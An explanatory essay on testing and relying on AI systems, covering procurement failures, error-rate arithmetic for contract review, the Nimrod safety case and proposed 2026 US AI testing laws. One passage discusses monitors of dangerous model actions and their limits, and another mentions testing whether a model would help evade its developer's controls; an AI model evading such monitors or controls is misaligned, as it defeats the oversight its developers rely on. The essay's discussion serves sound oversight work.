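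GAO found that none of the four agencies it reviewed systematically collected lessons from its AI purchases, even though the government has an online repository for sharing them. Each agency could therefore repeat FEMA's mistake. All four agreed to change their policies.

### Firms that checked too little

A firm can usually test AI on its own work more easily than an army can, but some firms have relied on it before testing it. In 2025 the Australian branch of the consulting firm Deloitte wrote a report on welfare rules for the Australian government under a A$440,000 contract. In October the Associated Press reported that a university researcher had found that the report cited nonexistent publications and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model, and it agreed to repay the last installment of its fee.

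Deloitte did not say publicly whether the model had caused the errors, and the government said the report's recommendations still stood. Whether or not the model wrote the references, the firm could have verified each one by looking it up, but it relied on them, evidently without checking them all.

The Commonwealth Bank of Australia measured call volume, which did not show whether it could do without the staff who answered the calls. In July 2025 it announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an automated voice assistant, which it said had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week. The employees' union replied that calls were increasing and that managers were offering overtime and answering phones themselves. In August the bank admitted that it still needed the jobs, apologized and reversed the decision, as Bloomberg reported.

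The bank needed to know how much work remained for its staff. If an assistant handles 2,000 easy calls but total demand rises by 3,000, the staff have 1,000 more calls than before, and those calls may be harder. The bank could have measured the remaining work at little cost by running the assistant for a few months before cutting any jobs.

### A measured gain

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a better-supported use of AI in customer service. They followed 5,172 employees of a software company as it gradually introduced an assistant that suggested replies, which the employees could use, change or ignore. Because some employees received the assistant earlier than others, the economists could compare people with and without it during the same months.

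With the assistant, employees resolved 15 percent more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled workers improved in both speed and quality. The most experienced became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

This evidence measures performance on the task itself, with real customers and with people and software working together. It justified giving the assistant to new employees, but the case was much weaker for the most skilled employees, a difference the average alone would have hidden. The figures come from 2020 and 2021, when language models were far less capable, so a firm should repeat the comparison to learn how a current model would affect its own staff.

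### A developer's limit on its own tools

Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models, has made progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into text. The developer already uses monitors based on such tools, but its reliance on them is limited. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), the team's Jack Lindsey wrote that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

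It can be sensible to use a tool without depending on it. Suppose a company's other checks catch 90 of every 100 dangerous actions by a model, and a new monitor would catch 60 percent of any group of them. Adding the monitor would catch six of the ten actions that the other checks miss, so four would get through. If the company replaced the other checks with the monitor, 40 would get through. The monitor is equally accurate in both cases, and the company can know which arrangement is safe only if it has measured how many dangerous actions the monitor misses.

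## How can an institution decide how far to rely on an AI system?

An institution can decide how far to rely on an AI system by counting the errors the system makes on the institution's own work, then weighing the harm those errors would cause against the effort of catching them. The count is of little use unless the cases are realistic, the scorer has nothing to gain from the result, and someone repeats the test when the system changes. Nobody has tested the procedure described here as a whole. Its steps are based on the histories of particular weapons and a few measurements of AI in use.

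### Six steps

Suppose a firm wants AI to read its supplier contracts and enter the prices, renewal dates and penalties in a database. It should first define the task and which contracts the system will handle, such as typed contracts in English of up to 40 pages. It should exclude scans with handwritten changes until someone has tested the system on them, because a single change in conditions can make a system fail, as the Air Force's target-recognition program did when only the viewing angle changed.

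The firm then writes down a claim, which might be that the system gets every term right in at least 99 percent of contracts, and what would refute it. Zero errors in a test of 299 contracts would support the claim. Seven or more would refute it, because a system that just met the standard would do that badly only about 3 percent of the time. If the result falls in between, the firm needs to test more. The firm has to agree on these numbers before it sees the results. The two sides in the Bradley dispute had not done this, so both could say that the same data supported them.

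The test should use the institution's own cases and staff. The Sparrow missile's success rate, for example, fell by more than half once ordinary squadrons fired it at home. The firm should draw contracts at random from its recent files and keep them from the supplier, who could otherwise train the system on them. It also needs to know what share of mistakes its employees catch, which it can measure by planting errors in some of the contracts. If they catch 30 of 50, their true detection rate is probably between 45 and 74 percent.

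Someone with no stake in the purchase should score the results. The Army's leaders read the Sergeant York's results more favorably than DOT&E did, and DOT&E did not answer to them. An AI model is a poor substitute for an independent person, because the models that Epoch tested favored their own work. An outside scorer need not cost much, because they can recheck a sample. If the firm's staff have marked ten of the 299 results wrongly, an outsider who rechecks 60 at random has about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one of the errors.

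The institution should then expand its use of the AI in stages, for the same reason that GAO wants the Pentagon to release the largest sums last. The AI might first work alongside employees who still do every contract themselves, then prepare entries for them to review, and later handle the simplest contracts alone. The Army skipped this kind of trial with its augmented-reality headsets.

Once the system is in use, the firm has to monitor it, retest it after each update and keep a working fallback. Before the failure at Dhahran, Army officials did not ask how long Patriot crews were running their computers. A monthly check of 60 randomly chosen contracts would find an average of 0.6 errors if the error rate were still 1 percent, and 3 if it had risen to 5 percent. The fallback needs people who can still do the job, as the Commonwealth Bank found when it had to reverse its job cuts. Employees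 could do one contract in 20 without the AI, which would keep them in practice and show how often people make the same mistakes.

The evidence for realistic testing is the strongest, because the Navy measured the Sparrow's decline. The case for widening use in stages depends more on weighing possible losses against possible benefits. Starting small limits the loss if the system fails but delays the benefit if it works.

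### Should the firm review every contract?

Suppose the system makes no errors in the 299 test contracts. The calculation that testers use for missiles then gives 95 percent confidence that its error rate, *e*, is below about 1 percent. An uncaught error costs the firm an average of *L* = $10,000, perhaps because a contract renews at a bad price. An employee's review costs *r* = $20 and catches a share *d* = 60 percent of the errors.

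If *e* is 1 percent, errors cost an average of *e·L* = $100 per contract without review. Review prevents *d·e·L* = $60 of that, so it is worth $20. In general, review pays when *r* is less than *d·e·L*. The expected cost with review is the price of the review plus the cost of the errors it misses:

*r* + (1 − *d*)·*e·L* = $20 + 0.4 × $100 = $60

The system therefore has to save the firm more than $60 per contract beyond its price. This threshold applies only if employees working without AI make no costly errors. If they make one in 0.5 percent of contracts, their errors cost the firm an average of $50 per contract, and the AI has to save only a little more than $10 in labor beyond its price.

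A lower error rate reverses the decision about review.

| Error rate | Expected cost without review | Expected cost with review |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 | $60 |
| 0.33% | $33 | $33 |
| 0.1% | $10 | $24 |

At an error rate of 0.1 percent, review prevents only $6 in losses and still costs $20. The two options cost the same when *e* equals *r*/(*d·L*), or one third of 1 percent. To show that the error rate is below this threshold, the firm would need about 900 contracts without an error. Its 299 error-free contracts support using the system with review, but not dropping the review.

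The true rate may be well below 1 percent, since that figure is an upper limit. But skipping review loses $40 per contract if the rate is 1 percent, while reviewing wastes only $14 per contract if the rate is 0.1 percent.

### When the arithmetic breaks down

The calculation assumes that reviewers catch 60 percent of the AI's errors, but the firm measured that rate with planted errors, which may be easier to spot than real ones. An ambiguous clause could mislead both the AI and the reviewer. A reviewer adds little without independent information and time to use it. If reviewers catch only 10 percent of real errors, review costs $20 and prevents $10 in losses.

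Errors may also come in groups. Suppose the 299 test contracts follow ten standard templates, and the system reads the contracts from each template either all correctly or all incorrectly. The firm then has ten independent trials, not 299, and can say only that the error rate is below about 26 percent.

Grouped errors also make losses less predictable. If a firm has 10,000 contracts a year and the system makes independent errors in 1 percent of them, the firm would almost always have between 70 and 130 errors a year. If the system instead makes no errors for nine years and then misreads one standard clause in 1,000 contracts, the average is still 100 errors a year, but the errors in the tenth year cost $10 million if no one reviews the contracts.

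An average loss calculated from a firm's records can miss rare, very large losses. Suppose one error in 1,000 costs $50 million instead of $10,000, perhaps because the AI overlooks an unlimited liability. The average loss per error rises to about $60,000. Review is then worth its cost even at an error rate of 0.1 percent, because the expected cost is $44 with review and $60 without it. The firm would probably never see such a loss in its own records, since at ten errors a year it should expect one about once a century. But a firm worth $20 million could not survive a loss that size, so it should send its largest contracts to a lawyer even if review costs more than it saves on average.

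An AI's overall error rate can change when the mix of cases changes, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the error rate is 0.5 percent for domestic contracts and 5.5 percent for foreign ones. If a tenth of the contracts are foreign, the overall rate is 1 percent. If the firm buys a foreign competitor and half of its contracts are then foreign, the rate rises to 3 percent, and the expected cost with review rises from $60 to $140 per contract. The firm could have foreseen this before the purchase if it had measured the error rate separately for each kind of contract.

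For some uses, a dollar value for *L* makes little sense. A commander choosing targets might instead set a limit, such as one mistaken target in 10,000. Showing that the software meets this limit would take about 30,000 realistic trials without an error, which is rarely possible. The commander therefore needs independent checks on each target, however well the software has done in tests.

### NIST's framework and federal purchasing rules

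Most of the six steps have a counterpart in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023. The framework divides the work into four functions. "Map" means describing a system's purpose, setting and limits. "Measure" includes testing the system in conditions close to actual use, with help from people who did not build it. "Manage" means deciding whether to go ahead, monitoring the results and being ready to switch the system off. "Govern" covers policies, training and responsibilities.

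Unlike the procedure for contracts, the framework also covers privacy, security and unfair bias, which a count of wrong prices does not measure. But it is voluntary, and it leaves each organization to decide how much risk to accept. A firm could follow it conscientiously and never write down what result would make it stop relying on the system. The break-even error rate is one way to set that limit.

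Civilian federal agencies have firmer rules, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out in two memos in April 2025. The memo on using AI, M-25-21, applies its strictest requirements to "high-impact" uses, such as decisions about people's benefits or safety. Before putting a system to such a use, agencies must test it and assess its likely effects, and they must monitor it afterward. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements, and they do not apply to national security systems.

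The memo on buying AI, M-25-22, is weaker because it leaves testing before a contract optional. Other purchasing rules may make testing harder. GAO reports that agencies must now generally buy commercial products when they can, and must sometimes use existing government-wide contracts. That saves time, but such a contract may not let an agency require tests, as FEMA found. The government could reduce this conflict by requiring testing and notice of updates in the shared contracts.

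### Safety cases and the Nimrod

An error count includes only the harms someone thought to count. For dangerous systems, engineers often write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting.

The main claim in a safety case for the contract system might be that no single error can cost the firm more than $1 million. That depends on narrower claims, including that the software sends every contract above that amount to a lawyer, even when the AI misreads the price. Writing these claims down exposes a possible flaw that an average error rate would not reveal. If the software uses the AI's own reading of the price to decide which contracts are large, one misread number could keep the most dangerous contract away from the lawyer.

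The British Ministry of Defence's safety case for its Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft missed the main danger. On September 2, 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan just after refueling in the air. It exploded about six minutes after the first warning, and all 14 people aboard died. Leaking fuel had touched a hot pipe in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not reach. In his speech *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, traced the risk to poor design and modifications from the 1960s onward (Haddon-Cave, 2013).

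The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, and the ministry's project team had finished it by March 2005, about a year and a half before the fire. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes the review's conclusion that a careful safety case would have identified the risk and prevented the loss. The people involved had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

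Those 30 years were weaker evidence than they seemed. The aircraft had aged, the ministry had modified it, and crews had flown it more intensively since the late 1990s, so its early flights were a poorer guide to its condition in 2005. Fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had been a warning, but people came to see them as normal.

The method made things worse. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the authors had to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, instead of looking for gaps in its safety. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, did not correct them, and the review held it partly responsible, as extracts in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* show.

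Haddon-Cave proposed keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases" and making them short, easy to understand, proportionate to the danger and "home-grown," meaning that the organization should not routinely pay a contractor to write them. In a December 2009 statement (*Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave, 2009), he welcomed the government's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including one for an independent authority for military airworthiness.

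A company could repeat the Nimrod mistake with AI by asking its staff to collect favorable test scores to support a claim that the system is safe. The people who know a system best should write its safety case, but they are likely to believe in the system. Someone else therefore needs the time, access and authority to look for ways the safety case could be wrong. QinetiQ's part in the Nimrod case suggests that calling an adviser independent does not ensure this scrutiny.

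### Who should test?

For ordinary errors, an institution's own staff are usually the best testers, as long as an outsider checks the scoring. The staff know which mistakes matter, and they can rerun a test the day a supplier changes its model. An outside evaluator who has never handled the firm's contracts might be more impartial but run a less useful test.

Most firms cannot easily test for other risks, such as whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon or evade its developer's controls. They also have little reason to pay for such tests, since most of the harm would fall on other people. The case for compulsory testing by outside evaluators or a public body is therefore much stronger for these risks. Those tests would not measure how well the model reads contracts, so a firm would still need to run its own.

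The United States has a small public body for this work, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reports that CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the time, it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

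A rule that forbids releasing a model before it is tested depends on the tester's capacity to test it well. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes this point about a proposal that relies on private assessors. It adds that with only about five leading developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of assessors. The claim about speed seems doubtful at CAISSI's present size, though Congress could change that with a larger budget.

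For now, AI companies hire their own auditors. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In early December the companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. They also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a report that calls the accord nonbinding, so a company that missed a deadline would apparently face only embarrassment.

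### Three bills in Congress

Three proposals before Congress in December 2026 would make testing compulsory for the most advanced models, but none is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), in the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

| Bill | Main sponsors | Who would test | How strict it is |
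|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organizations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organizations | A developer needs approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet standards set by the government |

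The SAFE AI Act goes furthest. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The regulator could also require "meaningful human oversight," but it would have to define that phrase better than the Pentagon has defined positive human control. Companies would face civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

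Under the MONITOR Act, a bad test result would have more force than one of DOT&E's advisory reports, because companies could not release a model to the public without approval. But they would also have a much stronger reason to influence the evaluators.

Whether federal rules should override state law is also disputed. *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act, introduced in July by Representative Jay Obernolte, was meant to prevent a patchwork of state rules. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws. Companies may therefore have to satisfy several regulators, but a weak federal test would not become the only test.

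### Cost, delay, secrecy and capture

Testing costs less per use when an institution uses the system more often. If an expert spends an hour on each of 299 contracts at $100 an hour, the test costs about $30,000, or $3 per contract for a firm that handles 10,000 a year and $150 for one that handles 200. The smaller firm could share the expense with similar firms, or skip the test and have a person check every contract.

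Delay can also cost money. If a new model cut the contract firm's error rate from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the firm's expected cost would fall from $60 per contract to $10, so each month of waiting would cost it about $42,000. The firm can't know this before it tests the model, which is a reason to run quick tests and small first stages rather than skip them. Legislation can also come too late. Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

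Some secrecy in AI evaluation is reasonable because evaluators need to see trade secrets, may discover weaknesses that would help criminals, and use test questions that lose their value once developers can train on them. But buyers cannot use unpublished results. An evaluator could keep the questions and dangerous details private while publishing the version it tested, the test conditions, the number of cases and how many the model failed.

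The hardest objection to answer is capture, in which the companies being examined gain influence over their examiners. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) says that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill under which developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. That condition rules out a bonus for a good report, but a company could still decline to rehire a strict evaluator. Anthropic called its proposals sensible. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the draft as much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and says it might make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

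Supporters of private evaluators think competition can keep the evaluators honest. Capitol Releases quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the organization Fathom, in favor of a competitive market of verifiers accountable for what happens in the real world. This could work for frequent harms, because a verifier who approved bad models would soon have a bad record. The argument is much less convincing for rare disasters, since a careless verifier might look as good as a careful one for years. A regulator could assign evaluators to companies and pay them from a common fee, so that no company could reward a lenient evaluator with more work.

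Public testers can come under pressure as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that officials might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry, while others thought the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Government evaluators who work inside a company for years, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, might also come to share its outlook. Rotating them between companies would help, though some expertise would be lost. Giving them the right to send their findings to Congress unedited, as DOT&E's director can, would also help.
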